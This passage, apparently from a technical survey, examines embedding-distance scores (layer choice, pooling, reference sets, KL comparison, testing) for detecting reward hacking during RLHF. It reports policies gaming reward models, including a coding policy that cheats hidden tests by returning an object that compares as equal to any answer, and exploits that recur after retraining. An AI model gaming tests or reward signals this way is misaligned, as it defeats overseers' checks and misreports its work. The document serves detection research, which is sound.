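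Huo and colleagues also used last-layer vectors in a distance score. They computed centroids from labelled responses and, during PPO training, discarded any new response more than 140 units in Euclidean distance from the nearest centroid. The resulting policy won 62.5% of comparisons, against 57.3% for ordinary PPO and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of responses at random. The last layer is therefore useful for this filter, but they didn't try other layers.

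*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) studied the policy's hidden states rather than the reward model's. Responses with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than responses with different labels, and the gap widened with depth. This also suggests that preferences are easier to read from late layers. But a distance score has to separate familiar from unfamiliar text, and a layer that separates good responses from bad ones may do that poorly.

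The evidence for using a middle layer is stronger in research on general embeddings. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compared every layer of three language models on a large collection of embedding tasks. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. The paper's explanation is that middle layers discard low-level noise without compressing the text too much.

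Newer embedding models don't all follow this pattern. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) kept a pooled vector from the final layer and varied only the layer that supplied additional token vectors. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B scored 80.16 with layer 20 and 80.10 with the final layer, and its scores varied by less than 0.8 points from layer 4 to layer 28. But jina-embeddings-v4 did best with its final layer, by more than 2.5 points. Results from one encoder therefore don't reliably predict the best layer for another.

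### Last token, response mean or whole-text mean

There are three common pooling rules:

- **Last token:** use the vector of the final token, usually an end marker.
- **Response mean:** average the vectors of the response's tokens.
- **Whole-text mean:** average the vectors of all tokens, including the prompt's.

Reward models are usually causal, so each token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones. Only the last token's vector can therefore reflect the whole text, and the head normally learns to compute a reward from that vector alone. The rule that a high reward forces a large Mahalanobis distance holds exactly only for the vector that the head multiplies, which is normally the last token's vector at the last layer. At layer 10, two responses with very different rewards could have nearly the same last-token vector, because later layers still have to bring in information from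 the other tokens.

At the last layer, the response mean includes token outputs that the reward loss doesn't directly train. The loss uses only the last token's output, so training changes the others only through weights that all tokens share. One layer earlier, the other tokens' outputs do affect the loss, because the last token attends to them in the final layer. This is an argument for taking the response mean from the second-to-last layer or earlier. Sahoo and colleagues averaged over tokens at the second-to-last layer, but they didn't compare it with other layers.

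### How a long prompt hides the response

In a causal model, the prompt's token vectors are the same whatever the response. If the prompt has 900 tokens and the response has 100, a mean over the whole text therefore gives 90% of its weight to vectors that policy drift can't change.

Suppose that, along some direction, the prompt's mean p and the response's mean s vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The pooled value 0.9p + 0.1s then has a standard deviation of √(0.81 + 0.01) = 0.906. If a response's mean is 5 standard deviations from its average, the pooled value shifts by 0.5, which is 0.55 of its own standard deviations, compared with 5 for the response mean alone.

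| Prompt tokens | Response tokens | Shift in the whole-text mean, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 3.54 |
| 300 | 100 | 1.58 |
| 900 | 100 | 0.55 |
| 9,900 | 100 | 0.05 |

Response tokens take in information from the prompt, so p and s are probably not independent, but even a perfect correlation would only lower the third figure from 0.55 to 0.50. The direction of the shift matters more. If the prompt's mean had a standard deviation of only 0.1 along that direction, the shift would be 3.7 standard deviations. Dilution is therefore worst for properties that vary a lot between prompts, such as topic, and milder for habits that appear mostly in the model's own replies.

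Subtracting two whole-text means for the same prompt removes the prompt completely only if the responses have equal lengths. With a 900-token prompt and responses of 100 and 300 tokens, the prompt has a weight of 0.9 in one mean and 0.75 in the other. The difference vector therefore contains 0.15p, where p is the mean vector of the prompt tokens, and a change in length can look like a change in topic. Averaging over only the response tokens avoids this.

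### What an average hides

Even the mean of a response's token embeddings can fail to show that the response is unusual. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which every text has two tokens. In familiar texts, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In unfamiliar texts, the tokens lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text have a mean near (0, 0), so no distance formula applied to the mean can separate them.

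An alternative is to compute a Mahalanobis distance for each token and then average the squared distances. Let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of the reference tokens, h̄ the mean of the response's n tokens hᵢ, and S the covariance of those tokens around h̄. Then

(1/n) Σᵢ (hᵢ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (hᵢ − μ) = (h̄ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h̄ − μ) + trace(Σ⁻¹ S)

where Σᵢ on the left is a sum over tokens. The first term on the right depends on the mean, and the second adds the variation within the response, which mean pooling discards.

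The next table shows the results of both methods on the example, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each coordinate of the reference tokens. One method fits its reference statistics to text means, and the other fits them to tokens. The third text repeats a familiar token.

| Tokens in the text | Squared distance of the mean | Average squared token distance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (−1, −1), familiar | 0 | 1 |
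| (−1, 1) and (1, −1), unfamiliar | 0 | 200 |
| (1, 1) and (1, 1), repeated | 400 | 1 |

The token score detects unfamiliar tokens but misses repetition, because each repeated token is normal on its own. The mean-pooled score detects repetition but misses unfamiliar tokens. Policies that exploit a reward model often repeat themselves, so a token score isn't automatically the safer choice.

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, compared the two methods on eleven datasets with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They tested whether a large distance indicated that the language model had given a wrong or poor answer, and did not test reward models. Distances computed from response means were mostly no better than chance. Averages of token distances did better on every dataset except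 SamSum, a set of dialogue summaries, where the two methods performed about the same.

The best layer also changed with the pooling rule. Response means usually worked best at the last layer, while token distances nearly always worked best in the middle layers. A layer chosen with one pooling rule could therefore be a poor choice for another.

Hofmann and colleagues instead learned which tokens to emphasise. Their method, AP-OOD, gives token vector zᵢ the weight

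αᵢ = exp(β q · zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β q · zⱼ)

where q is a learned vector and β controls how strongly the weights differ. With β = 0, all weights are equal and the result is the ordinary mean. With β = 1 and q = (1, 1), the familiar text in the example has weights of 0.98 and 0.02 and a pooled vector of (0.96, 0.96), while the unfamiliar text still averages to (0, 0). The two texts are now easy to tell apart.

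AP-OOD was tested on a news summarization model, using many learned vectors trained only on familiar texts. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar inputs, Mahalanobis distance on the mean also accepted 39.7% of unfamiliar ones, the best competing method 27.8%, and AP-OOD 4.7%. With vectors from the model's own summaries, which are closer to a policy's responses, Mahalanobis distance accepted 41.5% and AP-OOD 16.3%. The gain was smaller for translations, where the share fell from 84.3% to 70.4%.

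*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) suggests that averaging loses information in reward models too. It paraphrased responses without changing their meaning until the reward model reversed its preference. It then trained a small classifier to recognise the altered pairs from the difference between the two responses' mean activations at layer 12. On a dialogue dataset about harmlessness, the classifier's AUROC was only 54% to 59% across four reward models.

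The study then passed each token's vector through a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each vector as a combination of a few active features out of 16,384. Averaging these features over the response, instead of the vectors themselves, raised the AUROC to between 98% and 99%. The layer and the reward model were the same, so the token vectors contained the information before averaging.

Part of the gain may come from the order of operations, because a sparse autoencoder sets each token's inactive features to zero before averaging. In the two-token example, a feature equal to max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), where x₁ and x₂ are a token's coordinates, averages 0.5 for the familiar text and 0 for the unfamiliar one, although the two texts have the same mean coordinates. The larger number of features may also have helped.

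These classifiers were trained on labelled examples of the alteration, which a distance score doesn't have. When a different language model wrote the paraphrases, the sparse-feature classifier's AUROC fell from 98.8% to 89.6% and its accuracy from 94.6% to 72.5%. The results show that the middle layers of reward models contain useful signals, but they don't show that an ordinary distance score would detect them.

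### Combining several layers

A developer can average the vectors from several layers instead of choosing one. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2022) tested this on text classifiers built from RoBERTa, a 12-layer encoder with about 110 million parameters. Each token in RoBERTa attends to the whole text, so the first token can summarise it, much as the last token does in a reward model. The table shows the average AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on four benchmarks.

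| Layers | First token | Mean over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 96.74% | 97.04% |
| Average of all layers | 97.38% | 99.25% |

Neither change did much alone, but together they removed more than three quarters of the remaining error. Choosing the best subset of layers on the test data improved the AUROC by only another 0.3 points in one experiment, so using all layers was a reasonable choice. *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) also averaged over all layers, but measured how central a text was among the training examples instead of its Mahalanobis distance.

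Combining tokens and layers helped more when the text's length and style changed than when its topic did. For a classifier trained on short movie reviews, it raised the AUROC from 69.9% to 97.6% on another set of movie reviews with a different length and style. For news topics missing from the training data, the AUROC rose only from 83.4% to 83.8%. This could suit reward models, since policy drift often changes style more than topic. But the combined vectors also raised a probe's accuracy at predicting length from 49% to 91%, so part of the improvement may come from detecting length, which a developer can measure by counting tokens.

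Averaging layers has two other problems in large language models. The running vectors often get longer with depth, so the last few layers can dominate the average unless the developer rescales each layer first. Opposite shifts in different layers can also cancel out. Joining the vectors end to end avoids both problems, but 32 layers of 4,096 numbers each make a vector with 131,072 dimensions, far too many for an ordinary covariance estimate.

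Computing a separate distance in each layer is more practical. A covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions takes about 67 megabytes in single precision, and all 32 layers take about 2.1 gigabytes. The developer can standardise the distances on held-out familiar responses and average them without examples of failures.

To combine the layers, Vazhentsev and colleagues reduced the distances from all layers to ten components and fitted a linear regression on labelled answers to predict answer quality. In most of their tests, a few hundred labelled answers worked almost as well as several thousand. But the regression didn't always transfer to new tasks. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a version that also used the answer's probability scored 0.353 when trained on the same dataset and 0.122 when trained on others, where 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect.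 A reward-model developer should expect a similar risk, because a policy can find failures that weren't among the labelled examples.

### Practical traps

Truncation can change the last-token vector for reasons unrelated to quality. Suppose a reward model accepts at most 1,024 tokens, and the input is a 900-token prompt with a 400-token response. If the software cuts off the end, only the first 124 tokens of the response remain, and the last token is an ordinary word instead of an end marker. Both the reward and the distance may then be unreliable. Truncation becomes more common as a policy's responses get longer, so developers should track the share of truncated responses separately.

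Padding causes similar errors. Software often adds filler tokens so that texts of different lengths fit in one batch. If it pads a 100-token response to 400 tokens and then averages over all of them, the real text gets only a quarter of the weight. If the filler comes after the text, the final position contains filler instead of the end marker. Some tokenizers use the same token for filler and the end marker, so code that removes the filler may remove the real end marker too. Scoring the same response alone and in a batch is a quick check, since the two distances should be almost identical.

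The text must also end as it did in the reward model's training data. Leaving out the end marker, or adding a second one, changes which vector the head uses. Many models rescale the last layer's output before passing it to the head. This step can make two vectors identical if they have the same direction but a tenfold difference in length, so the reference and new embeddings must either all be taken before rescaling or all after it.

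The length of a response affects its mean-pooled vector even when the software is correct. If token vectors varied independently with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of n tokens would have a standard deviation of 1/√n. With a reference set of 100-token responses, an ordinary 25-token response would typically lie 2 reference standard deviations from the centre, and a 400-token response only 0.5. Real tokens are correlated, which weakens the effect, but if a policy writes longer responses as it drifts, they could still appear closer to the reference set. Averaging token distances avoids this bias because the expected average doesn't depend on the number of tokens.

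### Comparing a few options on held-out data

Trying several layers takes little extra compute because one pass through the model produces all of their vectors. *Contrastive Prompting Enhances Sentence Embeddings in LLMs through Inference-Time Steering* (2025) chose its layer this way, using a validation set. Layer 27 supplied the embeddings for two of its prompts and the second-to-last layer for a third, so even a change of prompt can change the choice. For a reward model, a short comparison could go as follows:

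1. Choose four layers, such as those halfway and three quarters of the way through, the second-to-last and the last. Combine each with the last token, the response mean and the average token distance, which gives twelve options.
2. Fit every option's statistics on the same reference examples, and set aside other familiar responses for testing.
3. Collect policy responses whose rewards people or a stronger reward model have checked, including some that the reward model clearly overrated.
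4. Using half of the prompts, measure how well each option separates overrated responses from sound ones, for instance by AUROC. Compare responses of similar length, so that an option can't win just by detecting long ones.
5. Test the best option on the other half, alongside the last token at the last layer. Switch from that default only if the improvement holds up.

The second half matters because the best of twelve options wins partly by luck. If all twelve were equally good and each AUROC had an independent standard error of 3 points, the highest AUROC would exceed the true value by about 5 points on average. All twelve are scored on the same responses, so their errors are correlated and the bias is probably smaller, but it could easily be larger than the difference between two neighbouring layers.

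## Choosing the reference set

The encoder, layer and pooling rule determine each response's position, and the reference set determines which positions count as familiar. Developers usually take the reference set from either the preference data or samples from the reference policy. Distance to the preference data indicates whether human labels cover a response. Distance to the reference policy's samples indicates how far the policy has moved since reinforcement learning began. The two distances agree only when the labelled responses came from the reference policy.

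### Label coverage and policy movement

Suppose that, on one feature, the labelled responses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while samples from the reference policy have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The table gives the distance of three new responses from each set's mean, in that set's standard deviations.

| New response | Distance from labelled responses | Distance from reference-policy samples |
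|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |

A policy that writes the response at 1 has moved far from the reference policy, but towards text that annotators often compared, so the reward for that response is probably sound. The response at 4 is less unusual for the reference policy, but the labels barely cover it. The response at 3 is average for the reference policy, so the reward model is already outside the range of its training data before policy training starts. Distance from the reference policy's samples can't show this.

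Such a gap can easily arise when developers use public preference data written by other models, or download a finished reward model. The usual description of the method assumes there is no gap. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), for example, describes a setup in which the reference model writes both responses in each pair, and the KL penalty then keeps the policy near the region where the reward model is well trained. The penalty's effect depends on the reference model having written those responses.

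### The reference sets of AdvPO and InfoRM

AdvPO measures label coverage. Zhang and colleagues build its matrix from the embeddings of both responses in every preference pair, so a response gets a low distance score if it resembles text that annotators judged, regardless of which model wrote it.

InfoRM measures how far responses have moved from the SFT model's, since Miao and colleagues estimate the mean and covariance from that model's responses. Their theoretical argument connects this distance to label coverage by assuming that the labelled responses are independent draws from the same distribution as the SFT model's. They call the assumption reasonable because developers typically collect preferences on SFT responses. But in their main experiments, they fine-tuned the SFT models on ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, and trained the reward models on Anthropic's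 helpfulness and harmlessness data, whose responses came from Anthropic's own models.

In the one-feature example, this assumption would put the centre of the familiar region at 3 instead of 0. It would also replace the variance of the labelled differences, which is 2 if the responses in a pair are independent, with twice the SFT variance, which is 0.5. The estimated uncertainty of a reward difference would then be twice what it should be.

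The mismatch doesn't invalidate Miao and colleagues' finding that hacked responses stand out. A response at 10 is 10 standard deviations from the labels and 14 from the reference policy, so it would stand out against either set. The choice matters more for moderate changes, which they didn't examine separately. Their summarization experiment used one dataset, Reddit TL;DR, for every stage, which should narrow the gap between the two sets. Their method improved on the baselines there too, but they didn't compare the two reference sets in either setting.

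If an open reward model's training data isn't public, samples from the reference policy may be the only option for the reference set. The score can still track movement away from the reference policy, but a small distance isn't evidence that the preference labels cover the response.

### How this compares with the KL penalty

The KL penalty also measures departure from the reference policy, using token probabilities instead of embeddings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual estimate for token t:

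penalty ≈ β (log π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) − log π_ref(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎))

where β sets the strength of the penalty and y₍<ₜ₎ stands for the earlier tokens of the response. A change in wording can be expensive even if it hardly affects the embedding. If the reference policy opens 1% of replies with "Okay" and the trained policy opens 60% that way, the first token alone contributes about 2.1 to the KL divergence.

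Conversely, a large shift in a feature always requires a large KL divergence. The divergence between two policies is at least the divergence between the distributions of any feature computed from their responses. For two Gaussians with the same spread, the divergence is D²/2, where D is the shift in the mean in standard deviations. In the example, moving the policy's mean from 3 to 1, towards the labelled responses, therefore requires a KL divergence of at least 8, while moving it from 3 to 4, away from them, can require as little as 2. The KL penalty can thus be four times as high for the move towards the labelled responses. Distance to reference-policy samples can also penalise that move more.

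Miao and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis and KL penalties on InfoRM, using GPT-4 as the judge. With Llama 2 7B, the policy trained with the Mahalanobis penalty won 57.0% of comparisons and lost 13.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness data. On the harmlessness data, it won 30.0% and lost 24.2%. The rest were ties. The researchers attribute the advantage to the policy's greater freedom in wording. Because both penalties measure departure from the same SFT model, the result supports measuring that departure in the compressed layer, but it doesn't show that SFT responses are the right reference set.

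### Staying close to the labelled responses

A penalty can instead depend directly on the reward model's training responses. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that the KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point even when better responses lie within the labelled region. Their method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), models the next-token distribution of the preference data, β(a | s), where s is the text so far and a is a possible next token. A token is supported if β(a | s) is above zero, and a response is unsupported if it contains any unsupported token.

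To test this criterion, they collected responses throughout policy training and paired each with the initial model's response to the same prompt. The proxy reward model agreed with a gold reward model on 75.91% of the supported pairs, about its accuracy on ordinary test data, but on only 58.10% of the unsupported pairs. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on, so other differences between early and late responses may explain part of the gap.

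During policy training, BSPO changes the value function, an estimate of the future reward after each token:

Q(s, a) = the usual estimate if β(a | s) > 0, and the lowest possible value otherwise

If a policy uses only supported tokens, the estimates for those tokens are the same as in ordinary training. A graded distance penalty doesn't guarantee this, because it usually lowers the reward of familiar responses slightly too. Dai and colleagues get the next-token probabilities with little compute by adding a language-model head to the reward model alongside its reward head. This addition hardly affects the reward model's accuracy.

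A language model never assigns exactly zero probability to a token, so the developer has to choose a small threshold to apply the criterion. Longer responses are more likely to contain a token below it. If each token of an ordinary response had an independent 0.1% chance of falling below the threshold, 26% of 300-token responses would count as unsupported.

Ackermann and colleagues let the policy move and correct the reward model instead. They argue theoretically that more labels on the SFT model's responses may not help. A reward model that can't match human preferences everywhere will make errors somewhere, and training keeps those errors small where labelled responses are common. Once the policy writes different responses, the reward model should be more accurate on those, but even unlimited labels on SFT responses would still favour accuracy on SFT responses. Reweighting the old pairs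 towards the current policy's responses makes training favour accuracy on those responses instead.

But reweighting can't make up for having very few labels on responses like the policy's. Suppose the labelled responses are Gaussian on one feature and the policy's mean has shifted by D standard deviations. Reweighting then reduces the effective sample size to about a fraction exp(−2D²) of the number of labelled pairs. For 10,000 pairs, that is about 1,350 after a shift of 1 standard deviation and about 3 after a shift of 2. Taking the square root of every weight raises the effective sample size after a shift of 2 back to about 1,350, but the weighted data then represent a policy that has moved only half as far.

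The method also needs the probability of each labelled response under the model that wrote it. Developers who use someone else's preference data often can't compute this.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes a reward model that adapts to the policy's changing hidden states during training. In its case study, an ordinary reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Hidden states can show how the policy has changed, but not what people think of the new responses.

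### Chosen responses, rejected responses or both

Annotators compare both responses in a pair, so a reference set meant to represent what the labels cover should include both. Leaving out the rejected responses makes ordinary weak answers look unfamiliar, even though the reward model has learned to score them low. For example, if chosen responses have a mean of 1 on some feature, rejected ones have a mean of −1, and both have a standard deviation of 1, then an average rejected response is two standard deviations from the mean of a set that contains only chosen responses.

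| New response | Distance from chosen responses only | Distance from both |
|---|---|---|
| −1, a typical rejected response | 2 | 0.71 |
| 3, beyond most chosen responses | 2 | 2.12 |

A reference set of only chosen responses gives the two new responses the same score, although the labels cover the first much better than the second. Adding the rejected responses to the set makes the two scores differ.

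Chosen responses can also supply the baseline for a difference score, as in AdvPO, where the quality of the reference responses seems to matter. On Reddit summaries, where the reference responses were good, AdvPO beat a version without them in 74% of comparisons and lost 17%. On Anthropic's dialogue data, where their quality varied, it won 36.5% and lost 30.5%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the references, though the datasets differ in other ways too.

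### Training examples, held-out examples and sample size

The training pairs are suitable for measuring coverage because the reward model learned from them, but they are unsuitable for setting a threshold. The network has adjusted its features to them, and the mean and covariance fit them better than they fit new examples, so their distances tend to be smaller. With nearest-neighbour distance, each reference example is also its own neighbour, at a distance of 0.

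For Mahalanobis distance, the size of the second effect is known when the data are Gaussian. Let n be the number of reference examples and d the number of dimensions. The average squared distance of the reference examples themselves is about d, while that of new examples from the same distribution is

d × (1 + 1/n) × (n − 1) / (n − d − 2)

The table shows how much larger than d this is.

| Reference examples | 128 dimensions | 4,096 dimensions |
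|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3% | 454% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 4% |

With 10,000 reference examples in 4,096 dimensions, an ordinary new response lies about 83 from the mean instead of 64, so a developer who compares it with the reference examples would think the policy has drifted. Regularizing the covariance matrix reduces the problem but also changes which directions influence the score.

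The same error affects the chi-squared test that Miao and colleagues use to decide which responses are outliers. They flag a response if fewer than 1% of SFT responses should have a distance that large. With 128 dimensions and only 1,000 reference examples, the test would flag about 14% of ordinary responses. They also discard reference examples outside a high-probability ellipsoid to make the set closer to Gaussian, which reduces the measured spread. In one dimension, discarding everything beyond 2 standard deviations lowers the standard deviation to 0.88 of its original value and raises all distances by 14%.

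A developer can avoid both problems by computing the statistics on the training pairs, without discarding any, and choosing the threshold from held-out pairs. The held-out pairs should use prompts that don't appear in the training pairs, because a second response to a training prompt is closer to the training data than a response to a new prompt. To check whether the reference set is large enough, the developer can split it in half, compute the statistics on each half, and see whether both sets of statistics rank new responses in nearly the same order.

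### One pooled set or a set for each prompt

Most distance scores compare every response with one pooled reference set, so a response can look familiar even if it is a strange reply to its own prompt.

Suppose half of the prompts are about cooking and half about law. On a feature that represents topic, responses to cooking prompts have a mean of −3 and responses to legal prompts have a mean of 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The pooled set has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3.04. The table shows scores for three answers to a cooking prompt.

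| Answer | Distance from the pooled set | Distance from responses to the same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| On topic, at −3 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Generic, at 0 | 0 | 6 |
| About law, at 3 | 0.99 | 12 |

The generic answer ranks as the most familiar under the pooled score because it lies at the overall mean, where there are almost no real responses. The pooled score also can't distinguish the legal answer from the correct one. Unscaled nearest-neighbour distance would flag the generic answer, which has no close neighbours, but not the legal one.

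InfoRM uses a pooled set, but the hacked responses that stood out in its compressed layer still included needless refusals and long irrelevant passages. The layer may therefore represent how well a response suits its prompt as well as its topic. Ordinary features may not capture this. If the SFT model refuses some harmful requests, the pooled set contains refusals, so with ordinary features the refusal of a harmless question may get a low distance score.

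A per-prompt score needs several reference responses for each prompt. A handful can't supply a covariance matrix, but they can supply a mean, and all prompts can share one matrix:

d = √((e − μₓ)ᵀ Σ_W⁻¹ (e − μₓ))

Here μₓ is the mean embedding of K reference responses to prompt x, and Σ_W is the covariance of response embeddings around their prompt's mean. Four responses to each of 10,000 prompts give 30,000 independent deviations for estimating Σ_W. Subtracting μₓ makes this a difference score whose baseline is an average of SFT responses, so the threshold has to allow for the noise in that average.

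Preference data usually contain only two responses per prompt, and none for a new prompt, so the K responses nearly always come from the reference policy. A per-prompt score therefore measures how far an answer has moved from the reference policy's responses. It can show that an answer is unusual for its prompt, but not whether annotators ever judged anything like it.

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2025) uses per-prompt references to calibrate the reward itself. It replaces a response's reward with the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that have a lower reward, counting ties as half. If four reference responses have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, a new response with a reward of 4 gets 0.75, and one with a reward of 7 or 70 gets 1. This removes the arbitrary constant for each prompt, and a very large reward counts no more than one just above the highest reference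 reward.

Balashankar and colleagues report that calibration reduces reward hacking and improves win rates. But calibration isn't a distance score. It can't detect a bad response that the reward model ranks slightly above the references, or distinguish between responses that all beat the references.

### Mixtures of tasks

Preference data often cover several tasks in unequal amounts, and the proportions affect every distance computed from the pooled data. Suppose chat responses have a mean of 0 on some feature, code responses have a mean of 10, and both have a standard deviation of 1. If code makes up half of the set, a typical code response is 0.98 standard deviations from the pooled mean. If code makes up 5%, the distance is 3.96, so most code responses score as unfamiliar. But in a set of 100,000 pairs, that 5% is 5,000 pairs, which may be plenty for the reward model to learn what people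 like in code.

Keeping a separate mean and covariance for each task solves this if the prompt determines which pair to use. Choosing the closest task instead would let an off-topic answer pass, as in the cooking example.

If there is only one reference set, its mixture of prompts should match the one used in policy training, or the average distance will be high from the start. Monitoring should also report each task separately, because an average over all prompts would change with the mixture even if the policy behaved identically on each task. Miao and colleagues trained mainly on equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts and found that the harmlessness prompts led to more hacking. They expected less hacking overall in a second experiment, which used twice as many helpfulness prompts as harmlessness prompts.

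### A reference set of known bad responses

A developer who knows what some exploits look like can also measure a response's distance from those exploits. Suppose ordinary responses have a mean of 0, known exploits have a mean of 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A harmless but unusual response at −3 and an exploit at 3 are equally far from the ordinary mean, but the harmless response is 6 away from the exploit mean and the exploit is 0 away, so the second distance separates them. However, a new exploit at −3 would look especially safe because it is so far from the known exploits.

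In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) built a detector of this kind before the bad behaviour appeared. It uses the hidden states of the policy, GPT-OSS-20B, rather than a reward model's. The policy solved programming problems, and its reward came from hidden tests that it could cheat, for example by returning an object that compares as equal to any answer.

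The researchers had another language model write three kinds of solution, in which the solver cheats, considers cheating but stays honest, or never considers it. They passed these texts through the original policy, which rarely cheated, and recorded the hidden states at one middle layer. A small network learned to compress the states up to each token into a few numbers, to predict the next ones, and to score whether the solver was committing to an exploit.

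The researchers then applied the unchanged detector to 553 responses from a version of the policy that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. It separated cheating tokens from honest ones with an AUROC of 99.5%. Flagging every response with at least 20 high-scoring tokens caught all the cheating responses. It also flagged 14 responses that did not cheat, though ten of them contained reasoning related to an exploit.

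In part of the analysis, the researchers trained the compressed states without labels. They then clustered the states and found that some clusters were associated with hacking. On average, cheating responses moved towards these clusters before the first token marked as cheating.

These results show that a detector fitted to synthetic bad examples can still work after the policy changes. They are weaker evidence that a simple distance to bad examples would work. One baseline scored each state by its position along the line between the average cheating state and the average honest state, which is equivalent to comparing its Euclidean distances to the two averages, and it did worse than the trained detector. The researchers also knew which exploits to expect, because the task's instructions described them.

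Developers using a preference-trained reward model rarely have a list of exploits in advance. Dynalize, the method that writes penalties during training, finds exploits and the responses that contain them, so it can supply a list afterwards. In the clinical counselling run, Baldo and colleagues collected 20 such behaviours. A reference set built from them could catch the same behaviours in a later run, but it needs to be used alongside a set of ordinary responses, because the next exploit may look different.

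### Refreshing the reference set

As the policy drifts, more of its responses exceed the threshold. Adding recent outputs to the reference set without labeling them lowers the scores but only hides the drift.

Suppose the set contains 1,000 labelled responses with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the policy now exploits the reward model with responses around 6. Adding 1,000 of those responses, also with a standard deviation of 1, moves the mean to 3 and raises the standard deviation to 3.16. The distance of a response at 6 falls from 6 to 0.95, even though the reward model hasn't changed and still overrates that response by the same amount.

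Replacing the reference policy with the current policy returns a movement score to its starting level but adds no information about what people prefer.

To refresh the reference set in a way that makes the reward more reliable, the developer samples pairs of responses from the current policy, asks people to compare them, and retrains the reward model on the old and new pairs together. Retraining changes the features, so the developer must then embed the whole reference set again, recompute its statistics and choose a new threshold. The new responses should count as familiar only after these steps.

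Even retraining may not be enough. Baldo and colleagues tried it in clinical counselling, where they had about 30,000 preference pairs. From their training runs, they built about 15,000 new pairs aimed at the exploits that Dynalize had found. In each new pair, the preferred response triggered none of the penalties and scored above the 75th percentile on the original reward model. The other response answered the same prompt but triggered at least one penalty.

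When a policy was trained on the new reward model, its score on the outside benchmark again rose and then fell while its reward kept climbing. Most of the exploits were different from those in the first run. The researchers conclude that a policy is likely to find other ways to exploit a reward model after developers correct specific biases.

The experiment covers one task and one round of retraining, and the new labels came from models rather than people. A language model judged which responses triggered penalties, and the original reward model helped choose the preferred ones. An exploit not yet on the list could therefore earn a high reward and enter the new data as a good example. Human comparisons of the current policy's responses might work better, especially if developers repeated them as the policy changed.

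Accuracy on the existing test set was 78.48% before retraining and 78.61% after, so it did not reveal the problem. A test set of old responses measures how well the reward model ranks old responses, so developers who retrain should also test it on newly labelled pairs from the latest policy.

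## Testing a score before training relies on it

A distance score is useful only if the reward model makes larger errors on the responses that score higher. Testing this requires responses from the policy itself, quality judgements more reliable than the reward model's, and a comparison with simpler predictors of error, such as length.

### Collecting responses and labels

The developer first trains a policy without the score and saves checkpoints, or copies of the policy at different stages. Choosing checkpoints by reward instead of training step helps cover the full rise in reward. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) started from each selected checkpoint and picked the next one whose reward was higher by at least a fixed amount. On one task, with three runs from different random seeds, this rule selected 10 or 11 intermediate checkpoints per run. The rule skips any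 period in which the reward stays flat, even if the policy keeps changing, so the developer should also keep the starting and final policies.

Every checkpoint then answers the same held-out prompts. With 500 prompts, five checkpoints and eight responses per prompt, the test has 20,000 responses. These responses should come from policy training and not only from best-of-n sampling, because the two can expose different faults. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, three reward models gave similar results in best-of-n sampling, but the policies trained with PPO on two of them soon deteriorated. *RewardUQ* leaves out policy training to keep the quality of the uncertainty estimates separate from the side effects of PPO or DPO, so its rankings can't replace this test.

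A gold reward model can label all 20,000 responses cheaply. Coste and colleagues used one with 7 billion parameters and proxies with at most 1.3 billion, to reflect that human preferences are too complex for a reward model to copy fully. Later, Ackermann and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model as the gold model, and *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* used the 13-billion-parameter UltraRM. Because the proxy in this set-up learns from gold labels, it is only a stand-in for the reward model that the developer plans to use. The test can show whether a type of score works at all, but to test the actual reward model, people have to compare new pairs of responses, with both responses in a pair taken from the same prompt and checkpoint.

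Noise in human labels makes every score look worse. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between annotators at 60% to 75%. Suppose the reward model ranks 20% of pairs wrongly, and annotators pick the worse response in a random 25% of pairs. A score with a true AUROC of 80% would then have a measured AUROC of about 61%. Collecting several judgements per pair recovers some of the difference.

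### Three measures of how well a score predicts error

AUROC here is the fraction of comparisons in which a pair that the reward model ranks wrongly, according to the label, scores higher than a pair that it ranks correctly. If two wrongly ranked pairs score 2 and 5 and three correctly ranked pairs score 1, 3 and 4, the wrongly ranked pair scores higher in four of the six comparisons, so the AUROC is 67%. A difference score applies to a pair directly. With a single-response score, a natural choice is the score of the response that the reward model prefers, since overrating that response would mislead training.

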